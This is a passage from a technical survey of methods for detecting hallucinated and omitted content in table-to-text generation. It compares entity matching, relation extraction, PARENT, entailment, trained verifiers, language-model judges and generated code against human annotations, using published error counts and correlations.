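In the example, q is 0.04. The sample implies a recall (r) of 71% (480 of 672) and a false-alarm rate (f) of 1.7%. With these rates, the formula gives the correct answer, 3.4%. With the rates that fit Liu and colleagues' data, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, it gives minus 1.2%, which is impossible. The metric's error rates on one generator can be useless for another that hallucinates less often and in a different style.

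Faille measured a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.66 for the matcher's reports of omissions. The true recall is probably lower, because the students concentrated on texts with at least one report, and omissions in the other texts could not count against the matcher. Faille accepted this limitation to avoid paying for many hours spent on correct texts.

### How reliable the judges are

All these checks treat human judgement as the truth, but researchers often publish too little to show whether it is reliable enough for that. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 27 were published without any measure of agreement between annotators, and only 22 with a description of any quality checks, such as a pilot study or training. Five had no definition of hallucination, and in 11 it was unclear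 what source the annotators had checked the text against. Researchers reported low agreement for only two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that those who got poor agreement tended not to mention it.

Unlike many researchers, Liu and colleagues reported the number of annotators and the agreement for both studies. They did not print the instructions, however, and for some entities the annotators' answers would depend on them. For example, BART generated the claim that Murray died in Jackson, which the table lists only as his birthplace. An annotator told to check whether the table contains the name would accept "Jackson", but one told to check whether the table supports the sentence would mark it as hallucinated.

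Even carefully annotated datasets contain many doubtful labels. Huang and Lane gave GPT-5-mini the sources and texts from all their datasets and asked it to find the hallucinations. It missed 2,524 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. GPT-5.4 then sorted these misses by cause and attributed 64% of them to errors by the human annotators. If that is right, about 16% of all the human labels were wrong. But no person verified the sorting, and GPT-5.4 may have attributed too many of a closely related model's misses to annotator error, so the real share could be much lower.

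Human errors, like the program's, distort the estimate most where hallucinations are rarest. In the worked example, the 400 unflagged entities included four real hallucinations. An annotator who wrongly rejected just 2% of the supported entities would add about eight false ones, raising the estimate of missed hallucinations from 192 to nearly 580. With three annotators and a majority vote, the same error rate would add less than one false case on average if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes would not be independent if the table were ambiguous or the instructions unclear, so it is worth having them discuss disputed entities before anyone calculates the rate.

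## Errors that entity matching cannot see

A text can be false even when every name and number in it comes from the table. Entity matching misses such errors, as well as wrong words that are not entities. A short table about one person gives a model fairly few chances to make these errors. The statistics of a basketball game give it many more, and researchers have counted the resulting errors by type.

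### What the missed errors look like

*Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2022) examines 3,016 sentences about politics. Four versions of the pretrained model T5 generated these sentences, each from a few cells of a Wikipedia table. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) describes a contest to find the errors in machine-written basketball reports. The first two examples below are about politics and the other three are about basketball.

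| Kind of error | Generated statement | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Maffei defeated Ann Marie Buerkle | Buerkle won by 567 votes |
| Value under the wrong attribute | A party won 58,860 of the 164 seats | It won 58,860 votes and 40 seats |
| Wrong ordinary word | Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley led them with 24 |
| Wrong comparison | The Nets out-scored the Kings 28-28 in a quarter | The quarter was a tie |
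| Misleading in context | After a sentence about the Grizzlies, Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | Thomas scored 15 points for the Suns |

The names and figures in all five statements are in the data, so entity matching has nothing to report. (The Gasol and Thomas examples come from a text that Thomson and Reiter pieced together from several systems' output.)

A generated text can also attach a value to the wrong entity. One WebNLG output quoted by Faille and colleagues gives a person, Liselotte Grschebina, a total area of 20,769,100,000, which is Israel's total area in the data.

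Arithmetic errors are slightly different, because the result of a calculation is often not in the table. One T5 model gave the winner's margin in a Wellington mayoral election as 1,354 votes. The table lists 24,881 votes for the winner and 24,705 for the runner-up, so the margin was 176. Entity matching would count both 1,354 and the correct 176 as hallucinated.

Some errors fit more than one of these types. Two of the T5 models wrote that Joseph F. Ada had been Lieutenant Governor of Guam under Governor Frank F. Blas, but Blas had served under Ada. Entity matching misses this error, which Sundararajan and colleagues classed as a context error but which could equally be classed as a wrong relation.

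Of the 528 errors counted across the four models, 233 (44%) were wrong words, mostly verbs and prepositions, and only 71 (13%) were wrong names. Another 80 were dropped or garbled foreign letters. Excluding these, the share of wrong words rises to 52%. Wrong words were the largest category for every model, including the biggest.

### How people found the basketball errors

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents the annotation method that the contest later used. The texts are about 300 words long and come from three systems published between 2017 and 2020. Three paid annotators read each text, with access to the game's statistics and to sports websites. They mark every error, classify it and correct it where they can. A researcher then combines their annotations and keeps the errors that at least two annotators found.

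Applicants to be annotators first had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of the 18 applicants, ten made no effort, four failed, and four passed, three of whom took the job. Each annotator took 20 to 30 minutes to check a text, and the total cost per text was about $30.

When a sentence could be corrected in more than one way, the annotators chose the correction with the fewest changes. Suppose a text says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. They would count this as one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers. Entity matching would miss the error however it was counted, since both players are in the table.

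The annotators judged whether a statement was true, regardless of whether the data supported it. The contest therefore measured factuality rather than faithfulness, and a correct guess about a team's next opponent did not count as an error.

The resulting list of errors is reliable. The annotators agreed well on error types (a kappa of 0.79), and *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) reports a later check of the doubtful entries by four people. If the entries on which the annotators had agreed exactly are counted as valid, 98% of the list was valid. Three of the four checkers were the original annotators, which may have raised this figure, although they did not see their earlier answers. More than one annotator is needed, because each alone had found only 82% to 87% of the errors.

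The contest used 90 texts, 60 for training and 30 for testing. The training texts contained 474 number errors, 334 word errors, 317 name errors, 51 context errors, 37 statements that the annotators could not check and one piece of nonsense. The total was 1,214 errors, or about 20 per text. Name errors account for 26% of these, so even a program that found every wrong name would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

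Of the 317 wrong names, 162 were teams and 128 were days of the week. These were concentrated in the last sentence of each text, which usually announces the next game. Many were wrong because the systems had no data about that game and generated the details anyway. Entity matching can catch an invented opponent because that team is not in the table. It is less reliable for weekdays because, if the table contains only a calendar date, it counts every weekday as hallucinated, including the correct one.

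### Table lookup in the contest

*Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy* (Garneau and Lamontagne, 2021) describes the entry closest to entity matching, which came from Laval University. The program applies two lookup rules. It reports a name error if a capitalized name does not occur anywhere in the game's statistics, and a number error if a number does not fit the row and column of a name in the same sentence. For the other error types, it uses simple classifiers trained on the 60 annotated texts.

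The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used a trained language model to compare each sentence with true sentences written from the data. The table shows both entries' results on the 30 test texts.

| Error type | Laval: recall | Laval: precision | Best automatic entry: recall | Best automatic entry: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.594 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.846 |
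| Number | 0.442 | 0.351 | 0.777 | 0.750 |
| Word | 0.357 | 0.137 | 0.514 | 0.483 |
| Context | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Not checkable | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0 | – |

Looking up names works moderately well for catching name errors. The published recall figures imply that 212 of the 622 errors in the test texts were name errors, a somewhat larger share than in the training texts, and that Laval's rule found 126 of the 212, which is 20% of all the errors. It also raised about 34 false alarms, some of which may be correct names that were missing from the statistics.

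The number rule is stricter than entity matching because it checks whose number each one is. It still found less than half of the number errors, and nearly two-thirds of its reports were wrong. Some of the wrong reports may occur because the rule tests every number against every name in the sentence. For example, if a sentence correctly gives 18 points for one player and 15 for another, the rule reports an error when the first player's row doesn't contain 15.

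The lookup was more useful as an aid to a human reader. When one annotator checked the texts using the program's marks as hints, recall over all types rose to 0.841 and precision to 0.879, and each text took 10 to 15 minutes. However, the annotator had already worked through the 60 training texts, and Garneau and Lamontagne did not test the same person without the hints.

### Why wrong numbers find a match

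The basketball tables have 628 records on average, according to Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, who built the dataset. Suppose that 30 of the 41 integers from 0 to 40 occur somewhere in such a table. A wrong number picked at random from that range then has a match with probability

30 / 41 = 73%

and entity matching would accept it as supported.

Thirty of the 41 integers is a reasonable guess. Thomson and colleagues print part of the table for one game, with seven players and the two team totals. Those nine rows alone contain 25 of the 41 integers, including every one from 0 to 15. Players' rebounds, assists and steals seldom exceed 15, so almost any wrong figure for them in this game would match a number in the table. The true match rate for wrong numbers is therefore probably above 73%.

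Searching only the right player's row would let fewer wrong numbers pass. Tobias Harris's row in that table contains ten different integers between 0 and 40, which lowers the chance of a match to 10/41, or 24%. If the program compared a number meant to be his rebounds with only the rebounds cell in his row, no wrong number would pass. But the program would then have to work out from the sentence whose number it is and what it counts, which is no longer entity matching.

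Spelled-out numbers are also hard to check. In the training texts, 130 of the number errors were in words such as "six", and another 34 were in "a" or "an" meaning one. A program that compares strings would count a correct "six" as hallucinated when the table has "6". If it converts words to digits first, it will accept most of the wrong number words. It would normally skip "a" and "an", because an entity recogniser does not mark them.

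Chance matches hardly matter for a table like Tom J. Murray's. The only year that appears by itself in the table is 1914, so under exact matching, a random wrong year from his lifetime has about a 1% chance of matching. Entity matching is therefore much better at catching invented years in short biographies than invented statistics in sports reports.

### Errors that no program found

All four automatic entries in the contest missed the same 84 of the 622 test errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these 84 by the kind of sentence they occurred in.

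| Kind of sentence | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| States a simple fact | 27 |
| Compares the two teams | 26 |
| Calls a player the "only other" one to do something | 14 |
| Needs data from outside the game | 11 |
| Describes a pair or group of players | 6 |

One text called Ben McLemore the only other Net to reach double figures in points. To verify this, a program has to check that McLemore played for the Nets and scored at least ten points, and that the text has already mentioned every other Net who did. Entity matching would check only that the team and the player are in the table.

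Even simple facts could be hard to check. One text credited Buddy Hield with 29 points, one assist, one rebound and one steal, but those statistics belonged to Eric Gordon. Both players and all the numbers are in the data.

The 84 errors that none of the four entries reported are 14% of the total, but a usable program would miss more. The best single entry missed 31% of the errors. Some entries also reported a great deal of correct text as errors, and two-thirds of the Laval program's reports were false alarms.

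Thomson and Reiter expect complex errors to make up a larger share of errors as generators stop making simple ones. Plain numbers made up 33% of all the errors but only 8% of the 84, which fits this prediction. Human writers' mistakes support it less clearly. In 40 published basketball reports, Thomson and colleagues found 63 errors, excluding statements the annotators could not check. Ten were wrong names and 37 were wrong numbers, some of them simple slips such as 43 minutes instead of 34. If a generator became as accurate as these writers, most of its errors might still be wrong numbers, and entity matching would miss many of them.

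### WebNLG texts with the right entities

Texts generated from much smaller inputs fail in similar ways. Faille and colleagues classified the errors in the 61 WebNLG texts that human raters had scored poorly even though the matcher had found more than 90% of the input's entities. Of the 41 texts from 2017, 25 mentioned every entity but had the wrong content, usually a misstated or invented relation. Another nine contained invented entities.

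Of the 20 texts from 2020, 15 had wrong or invented relations and two had serious spelling or repetition problems. These figures do not measure how common wrong relations are in general, because Faille and colleagues chose texts with high entity scores. But when a text passes the entity check and readers still reject it, a wrong relation is the most likely reason.

The reverse search, for names in the text that are absent from the input, would help detect the nine texts with invented entities. It would not flag the 25 texts with wrong content unless they also contained an unsupported name.

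Low coverage is sometimes an indirect sign of a wrong relation. One system placed the 11th Mississippi Infantry Monument in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania. According to the data, the monument is in Adams County, and Cumberland County lies to the north. Entity matching finds no hallucination because "Cumberland County" appears in the input, but coverage falls because the text omits Adams County. If the text had mentioned Adams County anywhere, coverage would have been perfect.

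### Extracting relations from the text

To catch a wrong relation, a program has to extract the relation from the text and compare it with the table. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush proposed a way to do this called relation generation:

1. In each sentence, pair every entity (a player, team or city) with every value (a number or one of certain strings).
2. Use a trained classifier to predict what the value means for that entity, such as points or assists, or that the two are unrelated.
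3. Look up each extracted relation in the table.

The relation-extraction score is the share of extracted relations that the table contains. For example, one system generated a sentence crediting Derrick Favors with four assists. The extractor should turn this into (Favors, 4, assists), which the table does not contain. Entity matching would accept the sentence as long as a 4 appeared anywhere in the statistics.

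Training the classifier needs no hand-labelled examples, because a program can look up each pair in the table to get its label. Some pairs have more than one possible label. If a player had five rebounds and five assists, the value 5 fits both. The training loss for a pair is therefore

−log (sum of the predicted probabilities of all the labels that fit)

which is low as long as the classifier favours any label consistent with the table.

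Wiseman and colleagues report that the extractor was more than 90% accurate and recovered about 60% of the relations in the records. Human-written reports scored 92%, reports from a program that filled in fixed sentences scored 99%, and reports from the best neural system scored 72%.

Thomson and Reiter tested the method in 2020 on 21 reports in which annotators had found 418 errors. They used an extended version that could also check weekdays and upcoming opponents. It detected 34.3% of the number errors, with 57.1% precision, and 38.8% of the name errors, with 75.5% precision. It cannot detect word or context errors. Overall, it found about a quarter of the 418 errors.

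Entity matching misses errors mainly because the text and the table have to express a fact in the same form. Basketball writers say that a player had a "double-double", meaning ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, but the table has no record for this. It lists points per quarter but not half-time scores, so the extractor had nothing to compare with a false half-time score of 64-52. The table also has no data on earlier games, so the extractor could not detect the error when one text gave a player 37 points over two games instead of 33.

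Training is another cause. Thomson and colleagues point out that the extractor learns only from facts that are in the data. It may therefore fail to recognise an invented fact as a relation, in which case the error is not counted in the score. Suppose a report makes 30 claims, half of them false. If the extractor recognises 12 of the true claims and only two of the false ones, the score is 12/14, or 86%. Something like this seems to have happened in the contest, where two systems scored above 87% on relation generation while averaging 19 and 17 errors per text.

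Relation generation may be worse than plain lookup at finding wrong names. Laval's lookup rule found 59.4% of them at about the same precision. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts, although the same three systems generated them. Still, lookup would plausibly do better on a name that is absent from the table, because it can flag the name without requiring any analysis of the sentence.

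### Rebuilding the table

Wang and colleagues proposed a more thorough check for WikiPerson in 2018. Someone reads the generated text, builds a new table from it, and compares that table with the original. A fact counts as correct only if both its attribute and its value are in the original table. A repeated correct fact counts only once.

Their worked example is the Korean singer Kim Da-som. Her table has 11 attribute-value pairs, and the table rebuilt from the text has seven. Six of the seven are correct, but the text gives her birthplace as Seoul instead of Gwangju. The scores are

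precision = 6/7 = 85.7%, recall = 6/11 = 54.5%, F1 = 66.7%

If a generated text says a woman was born in Seoul, but her table lists Seoul as the place where her career began, entity matching would miss the error because Seoul appears in the table. A table rebuilt from the text would list Seoul as her place of birth, which conflicts with the birthplace in the original table.

A stricter version of the score compares whole rows. Kim's table has one row for the start of her career, containing the date, the place and the work. The text gives only the date, so the rebuilt row counts as wrong. Five of the seven rebuilt rows are then correct, and the original table has nine rows, so F1 falls to 62.5%. This version can detect when a text gives the correct number of goals for a footballer but credits them to the wrong team.

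Wang and colleagues' best model reached 76.3% precision and 62.7% recall on data about people, so about a quarter of the facts recovered from its texts were wrong. Exact string matching works unusually well on this dataset.

They rebuilt the tables by hand because they considered the extraction software of 2018 too unreliable. That made the check accurate but too slow to run on thousands of texts. A language model can now do the extraction, as in the 2026 study of Formula 1 reports, but it has to assign each value to the right attribute. If it records Seoul as the place where Kim's career began, the false birthplace is not counted as an error.

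## Trained verifiers and language-model judges compared

Other automatic checks compare more than names with the table. Some count word sequences, and others use a model to judge whether the table supports a whole statement. The model-based checks can catch a wrong relation or an invented occupation, which entity matching misses, but they require more computation and often handle added content poorly.

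### Word sequences

PARENT, the score that Dhingra and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a generated text into sequences of one to four words. A sequence earns full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise its credit is

w = (words of the sequence that occur in the table) / (words in the sequence)

Precision is the average credit, combined over the four sequence lengths. Recall has two parts:

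recall = (recall of the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall of the table)^λ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the table gets. Reference recall weights each sequence by w, so a text loses little for omitting a name like "Silkworm" that is not in the table. For table recall, each record is scored by the share of its words that appear in the text in the same order. A text containing "Tom Murray" would score two-thirds on the record "Tom J. Murray". PARENT is the F1 of precision and recall.

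The credit formula is crude because it can give a supported phrase and an unsupported one the same score. In the Murray biography, "graduated from Union University" would earn 0.5, because only two of its four words are in the table. "Union University in France" would also earn 0.5, although the table supports only the first phrase. The metric therefore relies on the reference to distinguish them, by containing the correct phrase and not the false one.

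PARENT ranks systems well. Its correlation with human preferences on WikiBio was 0.912 across four kinds of system and 0.763 across thirteen settings of one system, far above BLEU in both cases. It does much worse on individual texts. When two texts described the same table, the one humans preferred got the higher PARENT score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

PARENT also gives full credit to an unsupported name that happens to be in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues thought a program was unlikely to add the same unsupported text as the reference. That assumption was reasonable in 2019, but a current language model has probably seen the Wikipedia article that the reference came from.

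### Entailment and questions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used one to check generated text against its data. They first turned each record into a sentence with a simple template. To find omissions, they tested whether the generated text supports each of these sentences. To find hallucinations, they joined the sentences and tested whether the combined text supports the generated text.

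In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text supports the riverside record and 0.04 that it supports the pub record, so the pub counts as omitted. It gave a probability of only 0.11 that the data support the text, because the data don't mention children, an addition that entity matching would miss.

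The hallucination check gives one verdict for the whole text. That works for a sentence or two about a restaurant, but a single unsupported detail makes a longer text fail, and the verdict does not show which detail it was.

On E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner's method agreed with a hand-written checking script on 93.3% of texts. They used only eight hand-written templates and did not train the model further on restaurant descriptions. Some of the method's mistakes resemble those of string matching, such as rejecting "cheap" for a price range of less than £20. Its accuracy against expert labels was also much lower on freer prose, at 70.0% on texts written by people compared with 97.8% on one system's output. Current models probably write more like people than like that system.

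Data-QuestEval, a method from 2021, checks a text by generating questions from it and trying to answer them from the data. To look for omissions, it also generates questions from the data and tries to answer them from the text. If a text gave Murray's burial place, the method might generate a question about where he was buried and find no answer in the table. This could catch wrong relations as well as invented names, but errors in generating or answering the questions make the score less accurate.

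### A verifier that labels each fact

XQDT, which Efimov-Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, is a language model fine-tuned to list the differences between data and text. It gives each fact in the data one of three labels and adds a fourth for content found only in the text:

- **Correct:** the text states the fact accurately.
- **Incorrect:** the text states it with one element wrong, or with subject and object swapped.
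- **Omitted:** the text leaves it out, or changes it so much that two or more elements are wrong.
- **Extra:** the text states something that the data do not contain.

Precision is the number of correct facts divided by the total number of correct, incorrect and extra facts. Recall has the same numerator, but its denominator counts omitted facts instead of extra ones. The invented biography of Marie Curie has three correct facts, one incorrect (Krakow), one omitted (her year of death) and two extra (the move to Paris and her husband). Its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/5.

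Hand-labelling enough training data would have been expensive, so Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created errors artificially. They took WebNLG pairs in which the text and data match and altered them, mostly by changing the data. If the text says that almonds belong to the order Rosales, deleting that fact from the data turns the statement into extra content. Adding a related fact that the text never mentions creates an omission. Replacing one element of a fact, or swapping its subject and object, creates an incorrect fact. This gave 28,249 training examples with errors and 7,177 without.

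The labels are fairly clean. In a manual check of 180 manufactured examples, the intended error was valid in 93.9%, but about one example in seven also contained an unlabeled error. A more basic limitation is that the "extra" content consists of ordinary statements that people wrote from the original data, which may differ from statements that a language model hallucinates.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores with human judgements on two sets of WebNLG texts. In the first set, people had rated precision and recall directly. In the second, from the 2020 challenge, precision is the product of the correctness and relevance ratings, and recall is the data coverage rating. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, multiplied by 100. MonoLR is a model trained to output precision and recall without listing errors.

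| Method | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, 2020 | Recall, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQDT, Qwen3 8B | 88.6 | 88.9 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 80.9 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| Entailment | 73.4 | 73.2 | 62.4 | 62.1 |
| MonoLR | 71.0 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Data-QuestEval | 61.2 | 58.3 | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| XQDT, Qwen3 14B | 60.2 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 62.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter verifier clearly leads on the first set but has almost no lead on the second, where the 2020 entailment method does about as well as GPT-5.1. Its score on the first set may also be inflated, because it was the best of a dozen fine-tuned models on those same texts. The 14-billion-parameter version did slightly better on manufactured errors but far worse on the first human set, so scores on manufactured errors are a poor way to predict which verifier will agree with people.

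### Added content

Extra content was the hardest type of error for the 8-billion-parameter verifier, the prompted GPT-5.1 and the entailment method. A model can copy an omitted or incorrectly stated fact from the data, but it has to find an extra fact in the text and word it itself. On manufactured WebNLG errors, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 81.7 for omitted facts and 18.0 for extra ones. Most of that gap comes from strict scoring, which required an exact match to the label's wording. When near matches received partial credit, its score for extra facts rose to 72.8.

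On the E2E restaurant texts, the methods only had to detect whether a text contained any addition. The entailment method still reached an F1 of only 31.8, the 8-billion-parameter verifier 23.3 and Data-QuestEval 6.3. But the human labels are a poor standard here, because the crowd workers' agreement about additions was only 0.104 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. Their agreement about missing content was higher but still low, at 0.369.

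Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also annotated the verifier's output themselves, on 60 KELM inputs paired with machine-written texts. On this sample, the 8-billion-parameter verifier did better on extra content (an F1 of 70.0) than on missing or incorrect facts (60.0 and 58.7). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the E2E scores partly reflect confused labels.

On KELM, the 8-billion-parameter trained verifier also raised false alarms much like those of string matching, and these made up 74% of its mistakes. It wrongly flagged the statement that Rosewood is located in the Division of Farrer, apparently because the data use the phrase "located in the administrative territorial entity". Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training texts that stay close to the data's wording. The verifier also missed an error that entity matching would miss, in a text stating that Max Frisch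 was nominated for a prize when the data listed him as receiving it. Overall, the verifier had an F1 of 68.9 and GPT-5.1 had 68.1. The verifier was more precise, but GPT-5.1 found more of the errors.

### Language-model judges

A prompted judge needs instructions, the data and the text, but no training. Researchers increasingly use such judges to study generated text, though evidence that the judges agree with people is mixed.

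*FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, which are too recent for the tested models to have memorised. Language models wrote short statements about the tables, and crowd workers highlighted the errors. TAPAS and TAPEX, two older checkers trained to judge statements against tables, had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 with the workers' judgements, while Llama 3.3 70B as a judge reached 0.53. TAPEX also gave most models lower scores on the new tables than on an older benchmark, but the workers found fewer errors on the new tables when the mix of subjects was the same.

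According to one statement, the film *Bird* won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards. Entity matching would accept the statement because the film and the festival both appear in the source. A language-model judge might detect that the comparison has no basis.

Language-model judges do not always measure what they are told to rate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Automated Evaluation for Long-form Table Question Answering*, had people rate 2,988 answers to questions about tables. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores correlated with the human faithfulness ratings at 0.628 on one dataset and 0.470 on the other. Its comprehensiveness scores correlated slightly better with those same faithfulness ratings, at 0.650 and 0.493. GPT-4o seems to have been judging general quality both times.

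The format of the data can also matter. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 methods on 100 texts from WebNLG 2017 and 100 new ones. On the 2017 texts, the average of three language-model judges did best, with a correlation of 0.635. Replacing the special characters in the data with spaces cut this to 0.367, but made almost no difference on the new texts (0.716 and 0.720). Huidrom and colleagues think the models had seen the 2017 data in training, so the judges may have been recognising familiar pairs as well as checking them. The best method on the new texts was BLEURT, a small trained model rather than a judge, with a correlation of 0.733.

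*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which answered yes-or-no questions about each text with their reasoning modes turned off. Measured against human labels on 220 texts, the judges were good at finding omissions, contradictions and corrupted names, but they did not detect unsupported elaboration. The prompted language models typically added unsupported details, while the older fine-tuned systems mostly omitted or corrupted facts. As a result, the judges made the prompted models look more faithful than the fine-tuned systems, although human annotators found faults in a similar share of both groups' texts.

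Entity matching might therefore be useful alongside a judge. It would flag an elaboration that introduced a new name or date, but not one made only of ordinary words. Letting the judges reason first might also help, but Priyanka and colleagues did not report testing this with their judges.

Agreement between judges can't replace agreement with people, because two models can miss the same errors. Two judges that Song and colleagues compared had a correlation of 0.666 on individual texts and 0.955 on system averages. A ranking of systems should therefore stay fairly stable if the judge changes, but it could still be wrong.

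### Entailment scores in a 2026 study

Some new work still uses entailment to measure faithfulness. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) tested models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They gave one of these models, LLaDA, up to ten example descriptions before each task. With five examples, its BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but its average entailment probability fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

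The references may explain part of this. One table gave a film's title, its year and the role of Evelyn, but no performer, while the reference named the actress. Examples like this would train a model to supply a name. LLaDA incorrectly named Maisie Williams as the performer. Entity matching would flag her name, but it would also flag the correct actress's name, because neither is in the table.

Merimi and colleagues did not calculate how well entailment scores agree with human judgments, but they labelled 30 texts per model by hand. None of GPT-2's labelled texts was faithful, yet its average entailment score in that setting was 0.297. LLaDA, with 47% of its labelled texts faithful, scored 0.615. The scores therefore rank these two models correctly, but they cannot be read as the share of faithful texts.

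### Code run against the table

A program can calculate the answer for claims that involve counting or comparing. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four language models write statements such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about tables with 15 rows. Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. When writing the functions, it saw the column names but not the values, so it had to write a general test instead of copying an answer. Running the functions on the table gave the verdicts.

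The study also comes closest to testing entity matching on recent models. Its "grounding" score measures whether a statement mentions only variables, entities and values from the table. All four models scored between 96% and 100%, but only 48.7% of the statements by Llama 3.1 8B were true according to the Python checks, against 93.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The weakest model had perfect grounding, so on this task checking names and values gives almost no information about accuracy.

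People checked 600 statements from each model and agreed with the code on 91.2% of them overall. The code wrongly rejected 172 true statements and wrongly accepted 39 false ones. Typical mistakes were treating "most" as "all" and rejecting an "either-or" statement because one half was false. The published percentages are enough to work out how well the code found errors for each model:

| Model | Agreement with people | False statements | Rejected by the code | Precision | Recall |
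|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 262 | 320 | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 148 | 190 | 76% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0% | 46 | 66 | 67% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5% | 21 | 34 | 59% | 95% |

The code caught nearly all the false statements from the three stronger models. Agreement was highest for GPT-OSS-120B, but 14 of the 34 rejections were mistakes, and accepting every statement would have given 96.5% agreement. Entity matching loses precision in the same way when a generator improves.

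### Costs and explanations

The methods differ at least as much in practical terms as in accuracy.

| Method | Work per text | Extra material needed | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | One recogniser run and a string search | None | Each unmatched name or missing record |
| PARENT | Counting words | A reference text | A score |
| Entailment | One model run per record, plus one | Templates, ideally one per attribute | Omitted records, and a verdict on additions |
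| Questions | Many model runs | Models that write and answer questions | Questions without a matching answer |
| Trained verifier | One run of a model of up to several billion parameters | Matched data and text for training | Each error with its type |
| Prompted judge | One or more runs of a large model | Instructions | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Generated code | One or more model runs, then a quick calculation | A model that programs well | A verdict and a test that people can read |

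Entity matching takes a few minutes on a graphics card for the whole WikiPerson test set. With about eight records per table, entailment would take roughly 270,000 short model runs. A language-model judge could take about 30,000 longer runs, or many more if it answered a separate question about each record. XQDT is slower on texts with more errors because it writes out each one.

Entity matching, PARENT, and a verifier with saved weights and fixed settings all give the same result every time if the software stays the same. A judge run through a commercial service is harder to reproduce, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Generated code falls in between. Anyone can rerun the finished tests, but asking the model again may produce different ones, and sometimes none. In Eida and colleagues' study, between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables dropped out for each model because a step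 failed.

Trained verifiers do not always need training data from the domain they check. XQDT verifiers with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained only on WebNLG, did about as well on the restaurant texts as versions also trained on restaurant data. However, both datasets consist of short facts and short texts, so a table of basketball statistics would be a much harder test.

### The missing comparison

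No published study seems to have compared Liu and colleagues' measure with these methods on the same texts. Huidrom and colleagues mention a similar entity matcher by Faille and colleagues but leave it out of their 29 methods. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues have no entity-matching baseline.

Results from separate papers can't be compared directly. For the 2017 WebNLG ratings of meaning, Faille's thesis reports a correlation of 0.72 for the entity matcher, and the XQDT paper by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues reports 0.83 for entailment. The higher figure doesn't show that entailment is better, because the correlation for BLEU also differs, from 0.44 in the thesis to 0.78 in the XQDT paper. The two evidently calculated their correlations differently.

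A fair comparison would test every method on the same tables and texts, including WikiPerson biographies, texts based on long inputs such as weather data, and texts from both old and current generators. At least three annotators would mark every unsupported span and every omission without seeing any method's results. They would also record whether each error involved a name, a number, an ordinary word, a wrong relation or an addition. The researchers would set all thresholds and prompts beforehand on separate texts, and run the language-model judges several times with the data in different formats.

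The results should give precision and recall for each kind of error and each generator, since one overall correlation would hide the differences between them. With 300 marked errors, the 95% margin of error on overall recall would be at most about six percentage points. Collecting 300 errors would take about 2,500 of GPT-4.1's texts on short Wikidata tables, at the 0.12 errors per text that Song and colleagues counted, but only about 120 of Qwen3-32B's weather reports, which have 2.53 errors each. The test should also count the errors that entity matching finds and a judge misses, because entity matching takes little compute and can be worth running even if the judge is better overall.

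## Using the measure to choose and change training data

Entity matching can score a model's training references as well as its output. On WikiPerson the two scores are nearly the same. The training references contain 0.096 unaligned entities per token, and the three models that Liu and colleagues trained on them in 2021 produced 0.091 (PG-Net), 0.093 (the Transformer) and 0.099 (BART). These networks are quite different, and only BART was pretrained, so the references are the most likely source of the similar rates.

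BART's rate also rose with more training references, from 0.077 after 100 training pairs to 0.089 after 2,500 and 0.099 after the full set. It was evidently learning to add names. Models can also learn to add very specific kinds of detail. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, describe plain-language summaries of medical reviews. Some of these summaries say how current the evidence is, giving a date that does not appear in the source text. Models trained on them wrote the same sentence with wrong dates.

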